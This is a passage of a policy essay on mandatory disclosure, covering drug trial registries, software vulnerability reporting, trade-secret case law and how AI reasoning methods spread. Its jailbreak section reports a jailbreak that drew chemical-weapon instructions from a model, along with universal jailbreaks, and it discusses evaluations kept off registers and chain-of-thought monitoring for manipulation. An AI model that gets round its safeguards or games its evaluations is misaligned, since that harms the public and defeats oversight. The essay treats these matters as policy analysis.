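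Mandatory disclosure can also change companies' behaviour before anyone reads a result. After the 2017 rule, results appeared sooner and more often, but trials took longer to finish, the gaps between early phases grew and companies put off related investments. They may have been waiting for rivals to test an idea first, though Krieger had considered this unlikely because waiting uses up a drug's patent term. Either way, a deadline for publishing results does not stop a company from delaying the trial itself.

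HEC Paris' *What influences pharmaceutical companies disclose clinical trial results or not* suggests that a company that drops a drug because of others' results may never post its own, so the next company would miss a second piece of evidence.

### Separating saved waste from lost advantage

When one company's reported failure leads a rival to drop a drug that was never going to work, the rival saves money and patients are spared a pointless trial. The first company has paid for information that its rival got free. This is competitive leakage, since the rival can spend its savings on a better project, but counting every benefit to a competitor as harm would ignore the gain to medicine as a whole.

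Some of the abandoned drugs might have worked, however. Drugs with the same mechanism are rarely chemical copies, and a small difference can change how well one works or what side effects it has. Krieger does not show how many good drugs companies gave up after misleading bad news, so the $2 billion cannot all be counted as avoided waste. New projects may have fallen because companies avoided repeating a failed idea, or because they stopped trying ideas that deserved a chance.

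Krieger also finds some evidence that shared information encourages risk. Companies with many rivals working on the same mechanism seemed more willing to start weak projects, perhaps because they expected to learn early from those rivals' results whether to stop. If so, disclosure makes experiments cheaper and should produce more of them, the opposite of what happened after 2007. Both effects could be real, and which is larger would depend on how much companies gain by waiting.

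A company loses more if disclosure helps a rival copy a success. The evidence on trial results is a poor guide to this loss because it is mostly about failures, and drug companies usually have patents on what succeeds. McDermott expects a different loss: buyers will offer less for small biotechnology companies once they can see all of those companies' past failures. Those lower offers would correct prices that were too high, without giving any rival a better drug.

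For AI, these studies are somewhat reassuring about reporting failed safety methods and training approaches. Rivals would save money, but much of the saving would come from not repeating the same failures. The studies are much weaker evidence about reporting methods that worked, because AI companies often protect those by secrecy instead of patents.

### Registration before results

DeVito and colleagues could calculate these compliance rates only because sponsors had already registered their trials and completion dates. If the website contained only results, a trial with withheld results would look the same as one that never took place. FDAAA also makes sponsors legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor cannot avoid the deadline by leaving an old date on the registry.

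The law requires registration within 21 days of the first patient joining. The main international statement of medical research ethics has asked since 2008 for registration before a trial starts, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Leading medical journals were already refusing, from 2005, to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* Like the genome project's funders, the journals controlled something that scientists badly wanted. The law also reached companies that cared less about publication. Applied Clinical Trials reports that new registrations rose from 250 to nearly 500 a week around the law's deadline in December 2007.

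Early registration also commits researchers to what a trial will measure. Otherwise, a researcher who records twenty outcomes can wait for the data, choose the best one and present it as the purpose of the trial. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared phase III trials in prominent journals with their registry entries and found at least one discrepancy in the results of 74 percent of them. Many of these discrepancies may be harmless, but a reader with only the article could not have found them.

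### What an AI register would have to list

An AI version of the drug registry would need entries for both evaluations and large training runs. Otherwise, a developer could avoid reporting on a model by never disclosing that it had trained it. The contents of each entry could be modeled on those in the drug registry.

| Part of the entry | Drug trial | AI evaluation | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
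| Subject | The drug and the disease | The exact version of the model and the ability under test | The purpose of the run and the planned computing power |
| Conditions | Dose and number of patients | Instructions, tools and number of attempts | New model, or further training of an old one |
| Main outcome | For example, survival after a year | The score or behaviour that would count as dangerous | The evaluations planned, and when in training they will happen |
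| Start of the clock | Last measurement of the main outcome | End of the last planned attempt | End of training, or the day the developer stops it |
| Ending | Results, a delay certificate or a reason for stopping early | The same | The same |

Some of the drug rules would need changing for AI. A trial takes months or years, so a sponsor who registers it 21 days after it starts still knows very little about the result. An AI evaluation can finish overnight, so the developer would have to register it before starting. Otherwise, the developer could look at the scores first and register only the tests whose results it liked.

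Developers also run automated tests constantly, and a register of all of them would be useless. The law could exempt informal tests, as FDAAA exempts phase 1 trials, but a developer might then run an evaluation privately first and register it only when it knew the model would pass. The law could make this harder by requiring each entry to state how many times the developer had already run the same test, or by making certain evaluations compulsory at set points in training.

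Registering a training run would also alert competitors to it, so the register would need tiered disclosure. The agency would receive the full entry at once, while the public would at first see only an entry number, a due date and whether the result had arrived, and further details later. The public part must show when a result is overdue, which the drug registry's confidential field sometimes prevents.

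Delay certificates would need more caution than they do in medicine. A company cannot put a new drug on general sale before approval, so a delayed result affects relatively few people outside its trials. But a company can deploy an AI model internally without approval. A certificate could reasonably postpone publication, but the agency should still get the result immediately. A one-year deadline would also be far too long for a model that might be in internal use for only weeks before release.

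Finally, someone has to notice when an entry is missing. A drug trial needs an ethics board, doctors and volunteers, so many outsiders know about it, but only a few employees may know about an AI evaluation. A large training run is harder to hide because it occupies a lot of expensive hardware for a long time, and a regulator could compare the register with data centre records. The regulator would have no similar way to find an evaluation that a developer ran overnight and left off the register.

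## Software vulnerabilities and who hears of them first

Everyone can read a drug trial's results as soon as they are posted on the US registry. People who find software vulnerabilities, flaws in code that an attacker can exploit, usually tell the software's maker first, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The maker then has time to write a fix (a patch), which is meant to give defenders a head start over attackers. China and the European Union have also made companies report vulnerabilities to the state, often before a patch exists.

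### One flaw from report to patch

On February 27, 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, reported one to Apple. The flaw was in Apple's system libraries, which are code that many programs share. Apple had 90 days to fix it before Project Zero published the details. Apple finished a fix on May 11, after 73 days. The fix reached the first known user's device the same day, according to Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's reports.

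Project Zero could then withhold the details for up to 30 more days. Willis (2025), who announced the team's current policy, explains that this period gives users time to install the patch. A company that misses the 90-day deadline does not get the extra 30 days.

Since July 2025 the team has also announced publicly, within about a week of each report, that it has found a flaw. The notice names the company, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. It is meant to help companies that build on other companies' software. For example, after a chip maker fixes a flaw in its graphics driver, people's phones stay exposed until the phone maker passes the fix on. With early notice, the phone maker knows to ask for the fix. Very little is known about when fixes reach users. By November 3, 2026, companies had closed 57 of the flaws that Project Zero reported that year, and for 46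 of them the team did not know when a fix had first reached a user's device.

Project Zero has no legal power over Apple, but its deadline has force because the team already holds the details of the flaws and can publish them. By November 3 the 90 days had run out on 46 of the year's flaws. Companies had closed 37 of these in time, three late and six not at all. The on-time rate was 80 percent, compared with 41 percent for the clinical trials that DeVito and colleagues counted. The comparison is a little unfair to drug researchers, since Project Zero reports mostly to large companies with security staff. Even so, five of the six flaws still open were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two of those five had been waiting since March 17.

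Coordinated disclosure began as a compromise between publishing everything at once and telling only the software's maker. In the 1990s many researchers posted flaws on email lists such as Bugtraq. This practice, called full disclosure, warns users but also tells attackers before anyone has a patch. If researchers tell only the maker, it may do nothing, and hiding a flaw does not stop someone else from finding it, as *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* points out. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how the CERT Coordination Center has mediated since 1988. The center takes in reports, arranges fixes among the companies affected and publishes a warning once the fixes are out, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

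### Whether publication speeds up patches or attacks

The evidence that publicity makes companies patch faster is mixed. In an early study, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang concluded that disclosure led companies to release patches sooner, especially when it came through the CERT Coordination Center. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted data from that study and found that the raw curve did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patching. But if finders keep the most dangerous flaws private and companies fix those first, a raw comparison will make published flaws seem slow to fix even if publicity helps. Both analyses look at disclosures that had already happened, whereas a deadline is a threat to disclose, so they offer only indirect evidence about deadlines.

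Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on 328 vulnerabilities during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They used records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no real users, so attacks are easy to tell apart from ordinary traffic.

In the simplest comparison, publishing a secret vulnerability without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a published one removed 0.48. A second method, which compared each vulnerability only with itself, reduced the estimated effect of publishing to 0.11 and estimated that patching added 0.17 attacks. A third, which also allowed for the time since publication and since the patch, predicted that patching a known vulnerability reduced attacks by 31 a day. That figure is hard to believe, because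 the average vulnerability attracted less than one attack a day and only 44 of the 328 attracted any. Publishing a vulnerability without a patch increased attacks under all three methods, but the estimated effect of patching varied in both direction and size.

A patch can also help attackers, because it contains information about the flaw it repairs. Arora and colleagues found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but 16 days after one was published with a patch. Coordinated disclosure therefore starts a race between attackers and everyone who has yet to install the patch. In the invented case of the water pumps, the software's maker might finish its repair in a month, but a utility that cannot easily switch off its pumps might take much longer to install it. The 16-day average is over two decades old, so it cannot be used to estimate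 how long that utility would have today.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full disclosure with disclosure to a limited group. Under full disclosure, attacks began earlier and reached more targets, but their total number stayed the same. The effect was greater when researchers were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because attackers choose times when defenders are busy.

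Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research which found that, in about nine of 15 months, attackers exploited vulnerabilities faster than defenders patched them. The research also found that when attack code was released could shift the advantage to either side. These findings support Project Zero's practice of waiting before it publishes details, although 30 days will be too short for some users.

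### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021 three Chinese agencies issued rules that changed who hears of a software flaw first. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that companies doing business in China must report vulnerabilities in products they make or use to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with both the product's owner and the ministry. The duty to report appears to cover other people's software. In December 2021 regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program that Alibaba did not own.

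Few companies can write and distribute a patch in 48 hours, so the ministry receives reports of many flaws before patches are available. The rules require it to share these reports with the police ministry and with China's national incident response team, which runs a database that partner organisations can access. Cary and Del Rosso found that the partners included the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Another partner, Beijing Topsec, was a military contractor with links to the hacking of the US health insurer Anthem.

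The rules and membership lists are good evidence that intelligence officers can get these reports. The evidence that they use them for attacks is less direct:

- In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security was delaying publication of serious flaws in another database, which it ran itself, so that its hackers could use them. This was before the 48-hour rule.
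- In 2022 Microsoft reported that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days (flaws with no patch) and called this a likely result of the rule. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concludes that fears of a stockpile had probably come true, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data.
- A US congressional commission is more definite. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the Chinese government.
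- Leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese security company, mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). These flaws came from a contest, so they do not show what happened to companies' mandatory reports.

It is also hard to tell how much the rule added, because the Ministry of State Security gets vulnerabilities from partner companies too. The number of partners grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023, and together the 2023 partners had to supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year. But the 48-hour rule gave the state access to the flaws that companies find in their own products or hear about from outside researchers, which it had largely lacked before.

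Meanwhile, the public learned less. From 2018 to 2020, the national response team's database listed a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, such as the software that runs water pumps. In 2022 it listed ten. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the software's makers were not hearing of the flaws, since reports from the ministry should have led to patches and public entries. One foreign company told them that it was reporting its own flaws to the ministry but getting no reports back, and that it was receiving far fewer reports than before from researchers in China. The duty to tell the state may therefore have made the people who could patch a flaw less likely to hear of it.

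The Chinese system could help defenders. If security companies can read the ministry's reports, they can watch for attacks before a patch exists, though Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that they have this access. Other governments also keep vulnerabilities for their own use. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the US process, in which officials weigh a flaw's intelligence value against public safety and generally favour disclosure. The US government chooses among flaws that it finds, buys or is given voluntarily, whereas China can require every company that does business there to hand them over.

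### Europe's 24-hour rule

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has an even shorter deadline but a narrower trigger. Since September 11, 2026, makers of digital products on the EU market have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that someone is already exploiting. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

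| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Discovery of a vulnerability | Active exploitation of a vulnerability, or a severe incident |
| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| First recipient | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A national incident response team |
| Later recipients | The police ministry, and the national response team with its partners | Response teams in other countries where the product is on sale, and ENISA |

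Any government that collects unpatched flaws has to keep them safe. Cary and Del Rosso argued in 2023 that if the US built its own version of the Chinese database, foreign intelligence services would try to break into it, both to steal the vulnerabilities and to learn which of their own operations defenders had noticed. They also doubted that the database would do much good, because companies had typically taken only nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019, and the US government has neither the authority nor the capacity to defend private networks in that time. The European system carries a similar security risk, because a single report can go to response teams in all 27 member states, and any of them could lose or misuse it.

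The EU's duty to report a flaw applies only once at least one attacker knows of it, so a stolen report would do less additional harm than it would in China. The harm could still be serious if a flaw known to one careful spy agency reached hundreds of criminals.

In exceptional circumstances, the team that first receives a report can also delay passing it on. ENISA then sees only part of the report until that team releases the rest (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). This reduces the number of places from which the details could leak, but other countries may not hear of an attack while it is happening. The security company AISLE (2026) announced that it had used AI to review the reporting platform's code before the first deadline. Such a review makes a break-in less likely, but it cannot stop officials who are allowed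 to read the reports from misusing them.

The first problems have been mostly administrative. The platform opened in English only on the day the duty began, and companies have to type each notification into a web form. Markovic warns that a company that picks the wrong national team may have to resubmit its report. Ireland has set up an emergency email address, but NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says companies may use it only when ENISA has declared the platform offline. After less than three months, it is too early to know whether the reports have prevented any attacks.

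### More flaws than anyone can fix

Coordinated disclosure developed when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person a long time, so the number of reports was manageable. AI has made finding flaws much faster. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use AI to look for flaws in important software, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after the software. That is about 22 waiting for every one marked as fixed. Some of those reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws before anyone updated the ledger, but the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

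A fixed deadline works badly with a backlog of this size. If a finder publishes thousands of flaws after 90 days whether or not patches exist, attackers learn of many they can still exploit. If it waits for every patch, maintainers lose a reason to hurry, and the finder holds a large store of unpatched flaws that would attract the same thieves as a government database. The finding that full disclosure does more harm in busy periods is also worrying, because AI could make every period busy. Finders could report the most dangerous flaws first and send a tested patch with each report, which would save maintainers more work than a longer deadline.

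The case for announcing that a flaw exists is also weaker when AI models make flaws easy to search for. Willis calls Project Zero's early notices "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", a view that was reasonable in 2025 but is harder to defend now. On August 25, 2026, Project Zero reported 14 flaws in Apple's image-handling software, and ten were still open on November 3. Anyone with a capable AI model could read the list and tell the model to search that software. Even without revealing the flaws, the list would show where a search was likely to succeed.

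Some vulnerabilities found by AI have no single vendor to notify. RSA, a common method of encrypting and digitally signing data, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an outdated form of RSA that uses 1024-bit numbers (about 309 digits). One weakness bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. The research took weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026).

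A finding like this should be released in stages. The owners of old keys need to know that they should replace them, but not how either attack works. Independent cryptographers need the full method to check that the claim is true, and makers of affected products need enough detail to find out where the old keys are still in use. The method could become public later, but it is hard to say when, because nobody can replace all the keys at once and some old devices may never get new ones. Other teams also learn from the announcement that AI agents can find such weaknesses in a few weeks, which may be enough to make them try it themselves.

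### Abilities that have no patch

The closest AI equivalent of a software vulnerability is a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Outsiders who find one often have no suitable person to report it to. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some such reports but require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements, which can prevent them from warning other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, that would tell all affected developers at once and let researchers publish after a limited time. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws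 to the CERT center.

Whether this would work depends on how quickly developers can fix a jailbreak. Google leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme and maintains that fixing one takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, the fix could reach users faster than an ordinary patch, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for all users at once, without waiting for them to install anything.

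However, blocking a jailbreak does not remove the model's dangerous ability. In research by one of the two authors, simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot add safeguards to copies other people already have. Even if the weights stay secret, another company may soon train a model with the same ability.

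A dangerous ability also differs from a software flaw in who finds it. Project Zero can put pressure on Apple because it is a separate organisation that can publish what it knows. When a frontier developer's own testers discover what its model can do, nobody outside the company has the details or can set a deadline, though a law could impose one.

It would be harder to set a date in law for making the details public. Ninety days after the water-pump finding, the pump software could have a patch, but the model would still be able to find other flaws. Defences would have to come from outside the model, through repairs to the software it can attack or, for a biological ability, through better medical preparation. An agency that heard of the ability within days could start that work, but it would have no good reason to publish the method on day 90 if the defences were not ready.

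## Court limits on forced disclosure of trade secrets

A US law that made AI companies disclose dangerous findings would probably be challenged in court on at least two constitutional grounds. The Fifth Amendment stops the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment, and a trade secret (information that is valuable because a company has kept it from its rivals) can count as property. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, including some freedom to stay silent. Courts have often allowed forced disclosure despite both amendments, but they have been much less willing to let a government publish the recipe for a company's product.

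### Pesticide data and a broken promise

The Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the leading case on trade secrets as property. To sell a pesticide, the chemical company Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit health, safety and environmental data. Monsanto objected to the EPA disclosing these data and using them to judge rivals' applications.

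The Court agreed that the data could be Monsanto's property. It decided whether disclosure amounted to taking that property by asking what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Congress had rewritten the pesticide law twice, so the answer depended on the submission date.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Would disclosure be a taking? |
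|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| 1972 to 1978 | The EPA may not disclose trade secrets | Yes, and the government would owe compensation |
| After 1978 | Any qualified person may ask for health, safety and environmental data, even if they are trade secrets | No |

In the middle period, Monsanto had relied on an explicit government promise, and breaking that promise would have destroyed the value of the secret. After 1978, the company knew the terms and could decide whether a registration was worth the disclosure. The Court held that disclosure on those terms is not a taking if the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

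The terms after 1978 were also fairly generous to Monsanto. Rivals who relied on its data had to pay for fifteen years, and the EPA could not reveal manufacturing processes unless disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The case therefore supports disclosing evidence of a product's dangers much more clearly than it supports disclosing how to make the product.

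Even when disclosure is a taking, the usual remedy is money. The Court said an owner who can sue for compensation afterwards cannot get an order stopping the taking. If a rule required disclosure within a few days, a secret could be public years before anyone decided what it had been worth.

### Cigarette recipes

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco manufacturers to give the state's health department a yearly list of the additives in each brand, in descending order of quantity. The department would publish information from the lists if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that this "could reduce risks to public health". Tobacco companies sued before submitting anything, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them by two votes to one in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002).

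Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, applied the usual test for whether a regulation amounts to a taking of property, which considers the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic damage and the character of the government's action. The companies had long kept their formulas secret, and some of their brands were worth billions of dollars. The state's reason for publishing was weak, because the law required only that publication "could" help.

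Massachusetts relied on *Monsanto*, arguing that the companies would know the terms before they submitted their lists. Torruella answered that Monsanto had received a valuable government benefit in return for its secrets: a registration, a period of exclusive use for new ingredients and payment from rivals. Massachusetts offered only permission to keep selling a legal product. He compared this to building on one's own land, which the Supreme Court had already said was not a benefit a government could trade for an owner's property rights.

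The opinion also cited two states whose rules the companies had followed without complaint. Texas collected the full list for each brand but kept trade secrets confidential. Minnesota published which products contained any of a few substances, such as arsenic and lead. Together these rules amount to a tiered disclosure system in which the regulator gets the full list and the public learns about specific hazards.

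All three judges wrote separately, so the reasoning carries less weight than the result. Judge Selya thought the companies' expectation of secrecy was enough to decide the case, and that Massachusetts could publish if it paid them. Judge Lipez dissented because the state might publish only a few harmful ingredients, though he agreed that publishing entire lists would almost certainly be a taking. He also relied on the state's promise of 60 days' notice, which would give a company time to go to court to block publication.

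A rapid public disclosure rule would remove that safeguard, since few companies could prepare a lawsuit in 72 hours. But reporting and publication can have different deadlines. A developer could report to an agency within days, and the agency could notify the developer before publishing anything it had marked as a trade secret.

The Supreme Court has since read *Monsanto* narrowly too. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the federal government argued that by choosing to sell raisins, growers had accepted a duty to hand over part of their crop. The Court disagreed, and described *Monsanto* as a case about a licence to sell dangerous chemicals. A model that can attack water utilities seems closer to those chemicals than to raisins, but California and New York do not require a licence to sell such a model, so neither state has an obvious benefit to offer in exchange for its developer's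 secrets.

### When a disclosure becomes compelled speech

A company can also object on First Amendment grounds to a disclosure that contains no secrets. A 2022 California law made large social media companies report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on contested political questions rather than state facts about a product.

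The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. It suggested California could have asked whether a company moderated certain categories of content without making the company define those categories. In February 2025 the state settled the case and agreed not to enforce the challenged reporting requirements.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is using the same argument against AB 2013, a California law on training data. Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including where the data came from, how many data points there are, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include personal information. It covers systems released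 since 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no exemption for trade secrets.

xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. In early March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI had to show that the information it would disclose was a trade secret, and that its property claim was too abstract to do so. The more precisely a company describes a secret in court, the more it risks giving away, though courts can reduce this risk by accepting evidence under seal.

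On the speech claim, Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to satisfy than strict scrutiny. California wants the still more lenient test for factual information about products. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28 and that the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, but legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling could undermine other AI disclosure laws.

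Hattingh (2026) argues in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that xAI's property claim looks weak. A developer can say that it filters its data without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries. California's position is harder to defend for models released before the law existed, because a company can avoid a future duty by leaving the market but cannot undo a 2022 release. Hattingh also concedes that disclosure to a regulator alone might serve some of the law's purposes.

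The summaries' vagueness makes them easier to defend in court but less useful. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that outsiders can rarely check such statements by questioning the finished model. A model may have learned from a book without reproducing it, and its answers cannot show whether the people in its data consented. To verify a summary, an overseer would need access to the data, but a law that made the data public would be much easier to challenge as a taking.

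### What rivals already know

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, identifies data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release as areas where outsiders know too little. It argues that more transparency in these areas would improve accountability, competition and public trust. One possible answer to the objection that this information is secret is that a company's rivals may already know much of it, so publishing it would do the company little harm. Where that is true, a disclosure requirement is also easier to defend in court, because information that is common knowledge among competitors is not a trade secret.

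The tobacco case shows where this argument can fail. The public could already see a combined list of every ingredient used in cigarettes, and companies had worked out the chemical composition of each other's brands but still could not copy them. A list of one brand's ingredients in order of quantity would have made copying much easier, which Massachusetts did not dispute. A small disclosure can therefore be more valuable to rivals because of what they already know. xAI similarly argues that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to competitors which data to collect, but it has not yet given the court a specific example.

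The argument is strongest for models that are already on sale. Competitors can test these models themselves, so they would learn little more from published scores. The argument is much weaker for an unreleased model, such as the one in the water-pump example, because competitors cannot test it.

Information can be dangerous to publish even if rivals already have it. For example, five frontier developers might all know a way around their models' safeguards that most criminals don't know. Publishing it would tell competitors almost nothing new, but it would show many more criminals how to get around the safeguards.

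### What a legislature could demand

Requirements to report confidentially to a regulator are the most likely to survive a court challenge. A trade secret shared with someone who must protect it remains a secret, so the company keeps its property. Congress or a state could probably require developers to report incidents, evaluation results and even some details of training confidentially, as Texas required cigarette makers to report their recipes. The regulator could also consult outside experts if they were bound to the same secrecy.

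The legislature would need to write any exceptions to confidentiality into the law from the start. If it promised complete confidentiality and the agency later published a developer's secret to warn water utilities, the developer could claim compensation, as Monsanto could for its data from the 1970s. An AI law could include the same exception as the federal law on toxic chemicals, which allows the EPA to disclose confidential business information when necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk.

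Public summaries are probably lawful if they are factual and do not reveal methods, although the Ninth Circuit could soon change that. A statement that a model completed an attack in seven of ten attempts is factual. A law that made a company explain publicly which political uses of its model it considers harmful would be much more like the law that failed in *X Corp.* Many safety questions fall between these two examples. Whether a model is "deceptive", for instance, depends partly on evidence and partly on how the term is defined, so a legislature would be safer defining the term and requiring companies to report only the result.

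Forced publication of training methods would be the hardest to defend, because it would completely destroy valuable secrets. A government could pay for the secrets, but the price might be enormous. It could also make publication a condition of a real benefit, such as a licence to sell dangerous models, though a court might still ask why confidential disclosure would not be enough. Congress has shown little interest in forcing companies to publish their methods. A bipartisan bill from March 2026 would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the largest models, but one of its sponsors, Don Beyer, said companies should not have to give away "their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

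Waiting to pass such a law could make it harder to defend. Hattingh argues that AI companies cannot yet claim a settled expectation of secrecy, because the industry is new and regulation was always likely. That argument will weaken if companies spend another decade investing under laws that exempt trade secrets. A rule that applied only to methods developed after it passed would surprise investors less, but Torruella held that passing a law does not by itself cancel the expectations that existing trade secret law has created.

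All of these cases involved products that companies sold. Monsanto wanted a registration, the tobacco companies could stop selling in Massachusetts, and AB 2013 applies only to systems offered to the public. A developer that uses a model only for its own research has no market to leave and no customers who need fair information about the model. The state could not describe disclosure as a condition of sale, and a court would have less reason to treat a public report as commercial speech.

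Torruella wrote that the Massachusetts law would have been unconstitutional if it had simply ordered companies to submit their lists for possible publication. A law that made developers publish the methods behind unsold models would closely resemble such an order. Congress could try to make disclosure a condition of a licence for very large training runs, but a court might decide that using one's own computers, like building on one's own land, is a right and not a benefit the government can offer in exchange. Requiring developers to report confidentially that an internal model can attack water utilities would be much easier to defend, because it serves an urgent public purpose and leaves their secrets intact. No court has yet ruled on either kind of law.

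## From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1: how fast a result spreads

Publishing a trade secret does less damage if rivals would soon have worked it out themselves, as can happen with AI methods. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and kept its method secret. Just over four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same thing, and published the method and the model's weights.

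### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

Language models can often solve harder problems if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported that the company had improved these chains through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

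The announcement also showed competitors that o1's accuracy kept rising as OpenAI put more computing power into training and as the model spent longer on each question. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI had not yet released that version of o1. Customers got an early version, o1-preview, which solved 45 percent.

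OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or the model's size. It published a few complete chains of thought as examples but hid the rest, so users saw only a summary that the model wrote. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison found it frustrating that customers were paying for reasoning they could not read.

OpenAI gave both safety and commercial reasons for hiding the chains. It wanted to check them for signs that a model was manipulating users, and it thought this would work only if it did not train the chains to look acceptable. It did not want users to see chains that hadn't been trained that way. It also cited competitive advantage. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, but none of them would have prevented OpenAI from showing the chains to a regulator in confidence.

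### What DeepSeek released

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by giving its general model, V3-Base, problems with answers that a computer could check, such as mathematics and programming tasks. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the right format. DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning to imitate.

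The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares a model's attempts at the same question with one another. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm scored each answer as follows:

score = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

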